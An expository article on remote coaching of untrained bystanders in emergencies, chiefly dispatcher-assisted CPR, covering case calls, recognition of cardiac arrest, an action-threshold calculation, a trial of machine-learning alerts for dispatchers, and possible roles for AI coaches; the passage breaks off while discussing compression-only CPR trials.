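# How AI Should Coach Untrained People Through Emergency Care and Other High-Stakes Tasks

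## Untrained helpers, remote coaches and AI

Emergency coaching is remote, step-by-step guidance that helps a layperson carry out an urgent task. A layperson here is someone without medical or crisis training who happens to be there. The coach is another person or, more recently, an AI system. By far the most studied form is dispatcher-assisted CPR, in which a caller follows a dispatcher's instructions to press on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. The dispatcher, called a telecommunicator in US guidelines, answers the emergency call, sends help and stays on the line. Dispatchers also coach callers through bleeding, choking and childbirth. On crisis lines, the help consists entirely of conversation.

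### A call in Charlottesville

Shortly before midnight one night in March 2024, a noise from her husband Andrew woke Katie Walker of Charlottesville, Virginia. She later described it to the University of Virginia, her employer, as "a huge gasping inhale". *Midnight Rescue*, the Journal of Emergency Dispatch's account from the dispatcher's side, adds that she first thought he was snoring and gave him a smack to make him turn over. When she switched on the light, his eyes were open and he did not respond.

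Andrew Walker was in cardiac arrest, meaning his heart had stopped pumping blood. A person in cardiac arrest is unresponsive and not breathing normally. The gasp was very probably agonal breathing, a reflex that can continue after the heart has stopped and that families easily mistake for normal breathing or snoring. Callers often report cardiac arrest as a heart attack, but a heart attack is a blocked artery, which can lead to cardiac arrest.

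Katie Walker called 911, the US emergency number, and put the phone on speaker. Meaghan Willis, a trainee dispatcher guided by a supervisor, moved quickly to instructions for CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation), which uses chest compressions, with or without rescue breaths, to keep blood moving. Willis read the instructions from the Medical Priority Dispatch System, a set of scripts that many emergency centres use. The scripts are a good example of a cognitive aid, which is a checklist, card, app or voice prompt that reminds someone of the steps of a task. Willis told Walker where to put the heel of one hand, to lay the other on top, and to push two inches deep at least twice a second. She counted aloud to keep Walker on pace.

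Partway through, Walker was horrified to remember that the front door was bolted and the house alarm was on. To go down and open the door, she would have to stop compressions on her husband. Willis told her to keep going and promised to tell her exactly when to run. By then Walker had been doing compressions for about ten minutes, relying on a CPR course she had taken twelve years earlier. Ambulance staff usually swap after four minutes.

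When the fire engine pulled up, Willis called for a handover, in which one helper passes the lead, and whatever they have learned so far, to the next. One volunteer took over the compressions and another began to ventilate. The crew attached an automated external defibrillator (AED), which analyses the heart rhythm and gives a shock if one is needed. Public models have voice prompts for laypeople. The first shock restarted the heart, but it stopped again, and the crew gave a second shock. Andrew Walker came home without brain damage.

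### The coaching cycle

During the call, Willis repeated a short cycle many times. The coach hears what is happening, judges it, gives one instruction, checks that the layperson has done it, and brings in help. Bringing in help, or escalation, starts early on an emergency line because the dispatcher wants the address before anything else. The order can shift, and some rounds skip a step. This is coaching because the next instruction depends on the response to the last one.

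The US registry CARES (the Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival) describes a training package that divides telephone CPR into recognising the arrest, giving the instructions, and coaching continuously while the caller compresses. A call from 2017 suggests that this coaching is more than encouragement. The Minnesota fact sheet *Telephone CPR (T-CPR)* recounts how Lindsey Bomgren, whose mother had collapsed in the kitchen, thought she was doing harm when she felt the ribs cracking under her hands. The dispatcher told her that this was right, kept counting, and reminded her to let the chest come all the way up between pushes. Bomgren held a current CPR certificate and knew the technique, but she still needed someone to tell her that the cracking was no reason to stop.

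Checking is the hardest step to do from a distance. NPR's *A 911 dispatcher helped a California woman save her husband's life* (2022) includes a recording in which the dispatcher has Annette Cline, who had no medical training, count her compressions out loud so that he can hear her pace. Often the coach has less evidence. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 recorded calls to the Scottish ambulance service in which dispatchers gave CPR instructions. Someone started CPR in 188 of them. In 87 of those, the evidence was the caller's word, and in eight the dispatcher assumed that CPR had started.

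### Why coaching is harder than answering a question

Someone who asks a doctor or a chatbot a medical question can usually reread the answer, ask again, or see somebody the next day, but a person being coached through an emergency has almost no chance to do any of these.

The coach can neither see nor touch the patient and depends on a description from someone who may not know what matters. *Increasing bystander CPR* describes a system in which dispatchers ask whether the patient is conscious and then whether the patient is breathing normally. If both answers are no, they move to CPR. In the call transcribed in WTKR's *Hear the 911 call between a Virginia Beach dispatcher and 11-year-old*, the girl says that yes, her father is breathing, he's snoring. Taken at face value, her answer would have ruled out CPR, but the dispatcher, David Fowler, took the snoring to be agonal breathing and asked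 whether she was willing to do CPR.

The layperson is also frightened, usually for someone they love. Most callers in the Scottish sample knew the patient, most often as a spouse, and only 8.5 percent were strangers. Farquharson and colleagues noted emotion as a possible barrier in 45.5 percent of the calls and trouble with communication in 48 percent, including distorted lines, difficulty hearing, and callers having to put the phone down to follow instructions. In just over half the calls, the dispatcher spoke with two or more people, so a coach cannot count on one attentive listener who remembers what was said earlier. Tone may matter as much as content. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Chesco man’s heart stopped* (2026), Terri Borzillo, whose husband collapsed in their Pennsylvania kitchen in November 2025, said the dispatcher's commanding voice left her feeling she had no option but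 to act. This is one grateful caller's memory, and people whose relatives died may remember their dispatchers differently.

A correct answer can still be a bad one if it takes a minute to read out. In the Scottish calls, dispatchers needed a median of 36 seconds to get the location and contact details, and another 151 seconds passed between recognition of the arrest and the first compression. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 58 studies, reports that survival falls by 7 to 10 percent for each minute without intervention. If each minute removes that share of the remaining chance of survival, a 151-second delay reduces the chance by about a fifth.

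Some mistakes are discovered too late to correct. In 2018, Rena Fleury, aged 45, collapsed in the stands at a high school football game in Cumberland, Rhode Island. Four people called 911. ProPublica reported that the call takers did not recognise a cardiac arrest or tell anyone to start CPR, and that a bystander with lapsed emergency training thought she was having a seizure. She went without compressions for perhaps five minutes, with two AEDs nearby, before anyone knew there had been an error, and she died. She might have died even with better instructions, since most people in her position do.

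### How telephone instruction became routine

In the first recorded case, in 1974, Bill Toon, a paramedic with the Phoenix Fire Department, talked a caller through CPR on a drowned child, who revived. According to *Not A Contest* (Fraizer, 2019), the tape circulated around the United States as an argument for paramedic legislation. Toon may not have been the first. Ronnie Wilson, a police dispatcher in Haleyville, Alabama, remembered coaching a mother whose baby was choking, but nobody recorded the call and he did not date it. He said he worked without protocols or formal training and sometimes read to callers from the ambulance crews' guide.

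Scripts followed in 1978, when Jeff Clawson, medical consultant to the Salt Lake City Fire Department, drew up 29 protocols. Each had key questions to ask, instructions to give before the ambulance arrived, and a code for the response to send. The script Willis read to Katie Walker came from the Medical Priority Dispatch System, which *BABY STEPS*, in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch, traces back to these protocols.

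*Dispatcher-assisted telephone CPR* reports that in King County, Washington, outside Seattle, bystanders gave CPR in 32 percent of cardiac arrests from 1976 through 1981 and in 54 percent from 1982 through 1988, after a telephone instruction programme began. This large increase is evidence that instruction changed what callers did, although a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the programme's effect from that of other changes in those years.

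Even so, the practice spread slowly. *911, what's your emergency?* (2024) reports that the US association of emergency medical service physicians has recommended since 1988 that dispatchers routinely give instructions before help arrives. The same review cites a survey from 2000 in which 67 percent of respondents expected to get such instructions from a 911 call about choking, bleeding, childbirth or a person not breathing, at a time when many centres gave none. According to Imbriaco and colleagues, resuscitation guidelines gave dispatcher-assisted CPR a formal role only after 2010. By September 2025, 24 US states required dispatchers to train in it, by law or statewide mandate, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026); Kansas's own bill had gone to a committee. Many centres elsewhere, especially in poorer countries, still have no formal programme.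 Even when dispatchers offer instructions, many callers refuse them, between 23.5 and 50.3 percent in the studies that Imbriaco and colleagues cite.

### How many people, and how many survive

About 350,000 people a year in the United States have a cardiac arrest outside hospital and 90 percent of them die, according to the American Heart Association (2025). The CARES figure is lower, at more than 250,000, because it includes only people whom ambulance services treat. The rest are presumably people whom crews do not try to resuscitate.

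The CARES registry's newest figures, in *2025 Data Highlights*, cover 140,427 treated cardiac arrests, and 10.5 percent of the patients survived. Bystanders gave CPR in 42.5 percent of arrests, excluding those that happened in medical settings or in front of emergency crews. Among adults, 71.4 percent of arrests happened at home, so the caller is often the patient's wife or husband. The median response time was 7.6 minutes.

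The average hides a wide spread:

| Arrests in CARES, 2025 | Survived |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the collapse | 4.3% |
| A bystander saw it | 16.1% |
| A bystander saw it, and the rhythm was one that a shock can correct | 33.2% |
| The same, and a bystander gave CPR or applied an AED | 37.0% |

Andrew Walker probably belonged in the bottom row, as do many of the people in news stories about dispatchers. Those stories are a poor guide to the usual outcome.

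According to CARES, bystander CPR can nearly double survival, and the American Heart Association says early CPR can double or triple it. These figures come largely from comparing patients who received CPR with patients who did not, and the two groups differ in other ways. For example, someone who collapses in front of a witness is more likely to get both CPR and a quick ambulance. It is therefore more certain that bystander CPR improves survival than how much it does. More patients could certainly receive it. ProPublica reported that nearly 70 percent of patients received bystander CPR in King County in 2017, compared with about 22 percent in Rhode Island in 2018.

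### Three roles for AI

People already take urgent questions to chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health guidance, in January 2026, and within weeks reported that about 40 million people were using it every day, some of them to decide whether they needed emergency care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites this figure and quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who calls language models "patients' first stop for medical advice". The figure is the company's own and covers all health questions, and it is unknown how many came from someone who was with a patient and trying to help. For most of these users, the main hazard is that the chatbot will rate a case as less urgent than it is (under-triage) or more urgent than it is (over-triage).

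Coaching asks more of a system than a rating does, and how much more depends on who else is on the line.

An AI system can help a dispatcher by listening to the call and flagging a likely cardiac arrest or showing a forgotten step on the screen, while the dispatcher talks to the caller. Its errors reach the caller only if the dispatcher passes them on. A fair test compares the same dispatcher's performance with and without the system.

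An AI system can also coach the layperson until a dispatcher takes over. The caller may be waiting in a queue or speaking to a call taker who has no CPR training. One American study in the review by Imbriaco and colleagues found that failure to transfer the call to a dispatcher who could give CPR instructions was one of the two main barriers. The AI system speaks directly to the caller, who would otherwise wait in silence for a minute or more. People might talk to the AI system instead of calling emergency services, so it has to get the call under way first and hand over cleanly once someone answers.

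In UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, Christopher Horvat, a physician who worked on the AI coaching agent ChatCPR, envisions AI complementing human responders by helping bystanders start CPR sooner and giving dispatchers standardised guidance. Researchers usually test such systems by scoring their instructions against a list of criteria or by having them coach an actor or language model playing an untrained caller. Imbriaco and colleagues warn that these simulations may fail to reproduce the distress and confusion of real calls.

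Finally, an AI system can coach where nobody else can be reached, such as at sea, in the backcountry, or after a disaster has taken down the network. If there is no signal, the model has to run on the device. An imperfect coach is easiest to justify here because the alternative is no coach, but the AI cannot escalate to a human, and no crew will arrive after ten minutes to take over. A person in cardiac arrest is very likely to die without that help, since compressions keep blood moving until a defibrillator can be used but seldom restart a heart alone. AI coaching can help more in emergencies that a layperson can sometimes handle without professional help, such as severe bleeding, choking or a birth.

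## Judging what is wrong and when to act

Someone has to decide that a patient needs CPR before anyone can coach it. Most dispatch protocols base this decision on the two questions described earlier, about consciousness and normal breathing. If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher suspects a cardiac arrest, sends an ambulance and begins CPR instructions without waiting for more evidence. Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues (2021), in *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, call this rule "no, no, go". A caller can answer both questions by looking and listening.

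### What the two questions sort out

*Increasing bystander CPR* follows 679 patients in King County in early 2013 whom dispatchers had coded as unconscious and who were not yet getting CPR. Only 135 of them, one in five, were in cardiac arrest. Among the rest, ambulance crews most often found overdoses, fainting and seizures.

Dispatchers then asked about breathing. They judged that 285 patients were not breathing normally, and 121 of those (42 percent) were in arrest. They judged that the other 394 were breathing normally, and 14 of those (just under 4 percent) were in arrest. The questions therefore identified 90 percent of the arrests, but they also led dispatchers to offer CPR for 164 people who did not need it. Callers gave chest compressions to 85 of them.

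The 90 percent figure is somewhat inflated, because dispatchers had initially coded another 37 people with cardiac arrests as conscious, which kept them out of the group. Some of them may have been awake when the call began and collapsed during it. King County also gives its dispatchers 32 hours of medical training, including six on cardiac arrest and CPR instructions, and reviews their calls afterwards, so few places with a new programme could expect the same result.

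### When the patient seems to be breathing

The second question causes most of the trouble. Agonal breathing moves little air, but it makes noise and moves the chest, so a frightened relative may reasonably call it breathing. *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing* lists words that callers use for it, including sighing, gurgling, moaning and snorting, and cites studies that found agonal breathing in as many as 55 percent of witnessed arrests. Patients who gasp also survive more often than patients who do not, so the misleading answer tends to come from callers whose relative has a better than average chance of survival.

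The wording of the question can change the caller's answer. In 2018 Sweden's emergency operator required dispatchers to ask whether the patient was breathing, but not whether the breathing was normal. A caller watching someone gasp could truthfully answer yes, even though the same caller could truthfully answer no to the King County question.

Many callers answer neither yes nor no. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) covers 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers dispatched as cardiac arrests. The researchers listened to the calls, sorted the callers' descriptions into 23 categories, and then checked what the ambulance crews had found. Some of the categories appear below, and one call can count in several.

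| What the caller said | Calls | Patient in cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, or gone | 92 | 98% |
| Not breathing | 265 | 87% |
| Not sure | 56 | 77% |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 69% |
| Gasping | 11 | 64% |
| Laboured, or struggling | 9 | 56% |

These percentages are too high to apply to emergency calls in general. Call-takers had been worried enough to dispatch every call in the sample as a cardiac arrest, and the sample leaves out calls in which a plain "yes, he's breathing" settled the matter. Almost half of the callers who said yes also said at some point that the patient was not breathing. Still, the figures are useful to a coach who is already worried. In these calls, about three of every four patients whose callers were unsure about breathing were in arrest, so a coach has reason to treat "I'm not sure" as a warning sign instead of just asking again. The Medical Priority Dispatch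 System, whose scripts these call-takers used, accordingly lets them dispatch a call as a cardiac arrest when an unconscious patient's breathing is uncertain.

Researchers have looked for better alternatives to the second question. *Optimization of Dispatcher Assisted (DA)-recognition of OHCA* (Malta Hansen, Juul Grabmayr and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 papers for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which issues the treatment recommendations behind most national guidelines. Some centres had skipped the breathing question at first, and others had asked callers to lay a hand on the patient's stomach. None of these approaches did better than the usual two questions, although no randomised trial had compared two protocols. The review also found little evidence on when a dispatcher should leave the script. This matters for an AI coach, which could follow a script perfectly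 and still mishandle a caller whose answer the script does not cover.

### How often dispatchers recognise an arrest, and how fast

Dispatchers' rates of recognising cardiac arrest vary widely. *Spontaneous trigger words associated with confirmed out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Tamminen, Lyden and colleagues, 2020) cites a systematic review with an overall rate of 73.9 percent and a range from 14.1 to 96.9 percent. The Finnish district it studied reached 96.2 percent. Part of the spread arises because researchers define recognition differently. One study may count an arrest as recognised when the dispatcher says it is one, and another when the dispatcher begins giving instructions.

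Byrsell and colleagues audited 936 Swedish calls from 2018. Dispatchers recognised 79 percent of the cardiac arrests. The rate was 85 percent after the researchers excluded calls in which recognition was hardly possible or unnecessary, for instance because the caller was not with the patient or somebody had already started CPR. The American Heart Association's goals for these two rates are 75 and 95 percent.

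The Swedish dispatchers were further from the time goals. Their median time was 113 seconds to recognition and 240 seconds to the first compression under a dispatcher's instructions. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets minimum acceptable standards of 90 seconds for recognition and 150 seconds for the first instructed compression. A high-performing centre should reach the first compression within 90 seconds, but only nine of the 560 Swedish patients who could have had instructed CPR got it that fast. King County's median in the 2013 calls was 148 seconds.

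Byrsell and colleagues estimate that 73 more patients in their sample would have survived if everyone eligible had received compressions within 90 seconds. They subtracted the survival rate of patients who did not (about 6 percent) from the rate of those who did (20 percent), then multiplied the difference by the number of late cases. Faster calls would plausibly save lives, but the figure of 73 is unreliable. Only 31 patients were in the early group, so the 20 percent rate reflects about six survivors, and callers who start that quickly probably differ in other ways too.

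Faster recognition would also remove only part of the delay. *Performance of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation integrating with mouth-and-nose covering instructions* compares calls from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before the pandemic, dispatchers recognised the arrest after a median of 71 seconds. CPR instructions began at 188 seconds and compressions at 246, so almost three quarters of the delay came after recognition.

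### Missed arrests and unneeded CPR

A dispatcher can err by missing an arrest or by starting CPR on someone whose heart is beating. In *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*, Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025) retain ILCOR's advice that dispatch centres use a standard algorithm, track how well they diagnose arrests, and look for ways to minimise missed arrests. The advice on missed arrests is a "good practice statement", ILCOR's label for expert opinion where direct evidence is scarce. Missing an arrest is the worse error because the patient will probably get no compressions until the crew arrives, and most such patients die. Someone who gets compressions by mistake will usually wake up, groan or push the helper away.

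The most detailed evidence on how much harm the mistaken compressions do comes from King County. In *Dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, White, Rogers and colleagues (2010) followed 1,700 adults for whom dispatchers had begun CPR instructions between 2004 and 2007. Of these, 762 (45 percent) were not in arrest, and 313 of those received compressions. The researchers searched ambulance and hospital records and telephoned people afterwards, and got complete information on 247. Twenty-nine of them had discomfort, and six, or about 2 percent, had an injury that the compressions had probably or possibly caused. Five of the six injuries were fractures, and nobody had damage to an internal organ.

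Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, also found few injuries. They pooled five studies of 1,031 patients who received compressions but were not in cardiac arrest, and counted nine with injuries, under 1 percent. Sixty-one died in hospital, none because of the compressions, according to the original researchers. The injury rate is probably too low, because they divided by all patients, including those nobody followed up, and counted fewer fractures in the King County study than White and colleagues reported. Williamson and colleagues also rated the evidence as very low certainty. The 2 percent from King County is the safer figure to use.

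A coach guiding someone an hour from the nearest ambulance cannot assume that the 2 percent figure still holds. Most patients in the review had compressions for less than five minutes, because a crew arrived or the patient stirred. Among people who really are in cardiac arrest, and who get far longer and harder treatment, 30 to 45 percent have injuries from CPR. None of the five studies looked separately at frail old people, whose ribs break more easily.

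National guidance nevertheless increasingly encourages rescuers to act before they are certain what is wrong. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) say rescuers need not worry about seriously injuring someone who turns out not to be in cardiac arrest. They also now advise calling 999 for anyone unresponsive, and checking the person's breathing while waiting for the call to be answered.

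### The action threshold

The trade-off between the two errors can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Let B be the benefit of CPR to a patient who is in arrest, and H the harm of CPR to a patient who is not. Starting CPR brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm H with probability 1 − p. It is better than waiting when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

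and solving for p gives the action threshold:

p* = H / (B + H)

The coach should start CPR when the probability of arrest is above p*. If the harm is small compared with the benefit, p* is small too, so it makes sense to start CPR even on a patient who is probably not in arrest.

The values of B and H used here are rough illustrations, not measurements. About 10 percent of patients in the CARES registry survive, and bystander CPR may nearly double survival, so let B be 0.05, or five extra survivors for every 100 true arrests. Suppose unneeded compressions injure 2 people in 100 and an injury is a tenth as bad as a death. Then H is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and p* is 0.002 / 0.052, or about 4 percent.

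The weakest number here is the tenth, which is a value judgement. The next table shows what happens when it changes.

| One injury is as bad as | H | Start CPR when the probability of arrest is above |
|---|---|---|
| a twentieth of a death | 0.001 | 2% |
| a tenth of a death | 0.002 | 4% |
| a quarter of a death | 0.005 | 9% |
| a death | 0.020 | 29% |

In King County, 42 percent of the patients with two noes were in arrest. Even someone who thought a cracked rib was as bad as death should start CPR on them. The rule of two noes is therefore very robust, and a dispatcher who wants to be "fairly sure" before giving instructions is demanding far too much certainty. Among patients the dispatchers judged to be breathing normally, just under 4 percent were in arrest. That is almost exactly the threshold for starting CPR if a cracked rib is counted as one tenth as bad as death, so not starting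 it is reasonable but not obviously right.

Both B and H depend on the case. If nobody saw the collapse, survival is only about 4 percent and B might be 0.02, which raises p* from 4 to 9 percent. H should include more than injuries, because compressions can delay the treatment that someone with an overdose or low blood sugar needs, and a false alarm ties up an ambulance crew. The formula also applies to other tasks. If a step would harm the wrong patient as much as it would help the right one, B equals H, and the coach should advise it only when the patient is more likely than not to need it.

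### What one more question costs

A threshold determines whether the coach should act on what it already knows, but the coach can also ask another question first. In a cardiac arrest, each question reduces the patient's chance of survival by the number of seconds it takes multiplied by the chance lost per second.

Imbriaco and colleagues report that the chance of survival falls by up to 10 percent per minute. At that rate, a patient who starts with a 10 percent chance would lose one percentage point in the first minute, or about one sixtieth of a point each second. In King County the breathing question took a median of 14 seconds, which would lower the chance of survival by 0.23 of a percentage point, equivalent to one extra death in roughly 430 arrests. If somebody saw the patient collapse and a shock can correct the heart rhythm, the starting chance is more than three times as high, and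 so is the loss.

Suppose that the King County dispatchers had skipped the breathing question and started CPR on all 679 unconscious patients, and that every caller had complied. They would have reached the 14 arrests that they missed, which at B = 0.05 is worth 0.70 lives. They would also have started 14 seconds sooner for the other 121, worth another 0.28. But 380 more people would have received CPR that they did not need, doing harm equal to 380 × 0.002 = 0.76 lives. Skipping the question is therefore slightly better, by 0.98 to 0.76. If the harm per unneeded CPR is 0.003 instead of 0.002, the total harm is 1.14 and asking is better. *Increasing bystander CPR* favors asking, because rare injuries would add up if dispatchers everywhere tripled the number of people offered CPR by mistake. That choice is defensible, but it is much closer than the universal use of two questions suggests.

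A third question would barely help even if it told the dispatcher with certainty whether a patient with two noes was in arrest. If it also took 14 seconds, it would spare 164 of the 285 King County patients unneeded CPR (a benefit of 0.33) but delay CPR by 14 seconds for each of the 121 in arrest (a harm of 0.28). A single missed arrest would wipe out the gain, and real questions are much less reliable. Anything else the coach would like to know, such as the patient's medical history or what happened before the collapse, can wait until somebody is pressing on the chest.

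Limiting questions is awkward for an AI coach because language models can produce a sensible follow-up at almost any point, and asking it is usually good practice in an ordinary medical conversation. In an emergency, a question is worth asking only if some answer would change the next instruction and that change is worth the delay. A long preamble also delays action, as does any cognitive aid that the helper must read first.

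### The Copenhagen trial

Software that listens to the call does not delay the patient's care. Copenhagen's ambulance service tested such a system from September 2018 to December 2019. The system predates today's language models, but the trial is still the best evidence on what happens when a dispatcher gets a second opinion from a machine.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a system that turned speech into text and estimated, every second, the probability that the call was about a cardiac arrest. For each suspected arrest, a computer determined at random whether the software showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only recorded the alert. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with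 a physician on board.

Over 169,049 calls, the system flagged 85.0 percent of the confirmed cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. But showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. Among 654 confirmed arrests, they recognised 93.1 percent when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, and the share of callers who received CPR instructions was similar (64.8 percent with the alert and 61.9 percent without).

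The trial's design partly explains this. The trial could compare only calls that the system had flagged, and dispatchers would have recognised the arrest in most of those anyway. They recognised 90.5 percent in the control group, which left room for a gain of only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a ten-point improvement, which was impossible even if dispatchers had followed every alert. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The trial rules out a large improvement, but a modest and worthwhile one is still possible.

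Dispatchers seem to have mostly carried on with their own assessment when an alert appeared. They recognised the arrest on average 20 seconds after the alert, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden from them. If they had followed every alert immediately, they would have recognised all 22 arrests that they missed in the alert group, and the others on average 20 seconds sooner.

Dispatchers had some reason not to follow the alerts, since more than four in five were false. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that following every alert would have caught 54 more arrests across the whole study and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who were not in arrest. Only about 3 percent of the additional alerts dispatchers followed would have been true. That is close to the illustrative threshold for starting CPR, so it is hard to call the dispatchers unreasonable. A 3 percent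 chance of arrest does justify asking again whether the patient is breathing normally, but the trial's protocol only let dispatchers ignore the alert or send a full emergency response. A prompt to repeat the question might have suited the strength of the evidence better.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the system also did not explain its alerts. A dispatcher could not know whether it had picked up a revealing phrase or misheard a word. Showing dispatchers the words that triggered each alert might have helped them tell good alerts from bad ones, but the trial did not test this.

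Since then researchers have produced more detectors but apparently no second trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 851 recorded calls in which software identified 36 percent of arrests within the first minute and dispatchers identified 25 percent. It also presents the Copenhagen trial as a validation of real-time support, which overstates a result that might be due to chance. A Korean model called DyLM-OHCA was trained on 158,973 call transcripts. According to OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, it separates arrests from other calls well within the first 60 seconds, but this is also a result about detection. *Optimising Telecommunicator Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) covers 62 studies from a literature search up to June 2024, of which only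 the Copenhagen trial was a randomised trial. A systematic review from July 2026, *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, includes just three studies on recognising arrests and alerting emergency services. Today's language models very likely understand a call better than the Copenhagen system did, but it is still unknown whether dispatchers would act differently because of them.

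### Doubt about the diagnosis and doubt about the next step

A coach can be very unsure what is wrong but quite sure what to do. After callers in King County answered no to two questions, cardiac arrest was slightly less likely than not, but CPR was still clearly the right instruction. In 49 of the Swedish calls, by contrast, the dispatcher had recognised the arrest but the caller could not move the patient, so the difficulty was how to do CPR where the patient lay.

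An AI system that treats doubt about the diagnosis as doubt about what to do will tend to leave the caller without an instruction. Asked about a man who has collapsed and is making odd noises, it may answer, correctly but unhelpfully, that this could be a cardiac arrest, a seizure or a faint. It should tell the caller what to do and what observation would change that instruction, rather than how confident it is in the diagnosis. For CPR, the observation is the patient reacting to the compressions, as a patient who is not in arrest often will. Perera and colleagues similarly recommend that call-takers presume an arrest in an unconscious patient with abnormal breathing until something proves otherwise.

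Research on how AI systems should express uncertainty mostly concerns people with time to think. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often, and got more questions right. They seem to have done better because they rejected wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations raise their confidence even when the answers are no better.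 Wording that matched the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy.

These results should not be applied directly to emergency care, because the experiments scored agreeing with a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equal errors. In a suspected cardiac arrest, withholding compressions from someone who needs them is far worse than giving them to someone who doesn't. Suppose a hedge makes one caller in ten decide not to start. Among 1,000 patients with two noes, that leaves 100 without compressions, about 42 of them in arrest. With the illustrative values used above, roughly two people die who would have lived, while the injuries avoided are worth about a tenth of one life. A hedge helps when listeners can independently tell good advice from bad, and a layperson in this situation has almost no way to do that.

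Hesitation alone also does harm. In the Scottish calls that Farquharson and colleagues studied, callers who voiced a fear of doing harm took a median of 110 seconds to begin CPR after the instruction, compared with 51 seconds for other callers. Only about 17 callers voiced this fear, so the estimate is imprecise, and the delay came from their own fear rather than from anything the dispatcher said. But a coach who sounds doubtful seems unlikely to make such a caller act sooner.

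An AI coach can do all this without claiming certainty it lacks. It can say, "He may be in cardiac arrest. Push hard on his chest now. If he moves or pushes you away, stop and tell me." The first sentence expresses the doubt, where it does little harm, and the last tells the caller what to do if the guess was wrong. If the AI is advising a dispatcher instead, it should probably put the probability and the evidence for it on the screen, because a dispatcher can check them by asking a question. Both suggestions are inferences from calls and from experiments without patients, and a trial with simulated callers could test them fairly cheaply.

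## Giving and correcting CPR instructions

After deciding to act, a coach has to get a frightened person to start pressing on a chest within seconds and to keep pressing fast and deep enough to move blood. Official advice on how to do this is stronger than the research supports.

### The evidence that instructions save lives

ILCOR recommends that dispatch centres have systems that let call handlers give CPR instructions, and that dispatchers give them for adults in cardiac arrest. Bray and colleagues list both as strong recommendations based on very low-certainty evidence. A strong recommendation means the panel thinks almost every dispatch centre should follow it, while very low certainty means the true effect could be quite different from the one the studies measured. A panel can reasonably hold both views when the instructions could save a life, cost little and seldom lead to injury.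 Thin evidence is normal in resuscitation. By the American Heart Association's count, only 11 of the 760 recommendations in its 2025 guidelines rest on evidence of the highest grade.

The review *Telephone-assisted CPR* notes that large randomised trials of telephone instruction are lacking. Nobody is likely to run one now, because half the callers would have to go without instructions, so researchers compare groups of patients or periods of time instead. In Helsinki, among patients with a rhythm that a shock can correct, 43 percent survived with CPR instructions from the dispatcher and 32 percent survived without them. In South Korea, survival rose from 7.1 to 9.4 percent after telephone CPR began. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the instructions, because dispatchers tend to give them on calls that are going well in other ways, with a caller who is beside the patient and able to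 listen, and other parts of Korean emergency care may have improved over the same years.

*Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024), a review of 31 studies for ILCOR, includes a much larger study by Ong and colleagues (2022). It followed 170,687 patients at sites that chose between a comprehensive programme with a quality-improvement tool, a basic package, and nothing new. The odds of bystander CPR improved 1.86 times as much at the comprehensive sites as at the control sites, while the basic sites improved no more than the control sites. The more motivated sites probably chose the comprehensive programme, which would exaggerate the difference. Still, the results suggest that giving dispatchers a script achieves little unless someone also checks how they use it.

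CPR instructions very probably save lives, but nobody knows how many, and it is easy to overstate a programme's effect. In another study from the review, Ro and colleagues (2018) compared 11,616 Korean cardiac arrests from before and after dispatch was centralised. The share of patients who received coached CPR rose by 34 percentage points, from 16.6 to 50.6 percent. But uncoached CPR fell from 28.1 to 12.0 percent, so the total rose by only 18 points. Almost half of the apparent gain came from callers who would probably have started CPR anyway.

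### Compressions alone or with breaths

Dispatchers used to teach mouth-to-mouth breathing along with compressions, and three randomised trials tested whether they should leave the breaths out.

*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation by chest compression alone or with mouth-to-mouth ventilation* (Hallstrom et al., 2000) found that Seattle dispatchers took 1.4 minutes less to give instructions for chest compressions alone than for compressions with rescue breaths. They finished the compression-only instructions in 81 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent when they also taught breaths.

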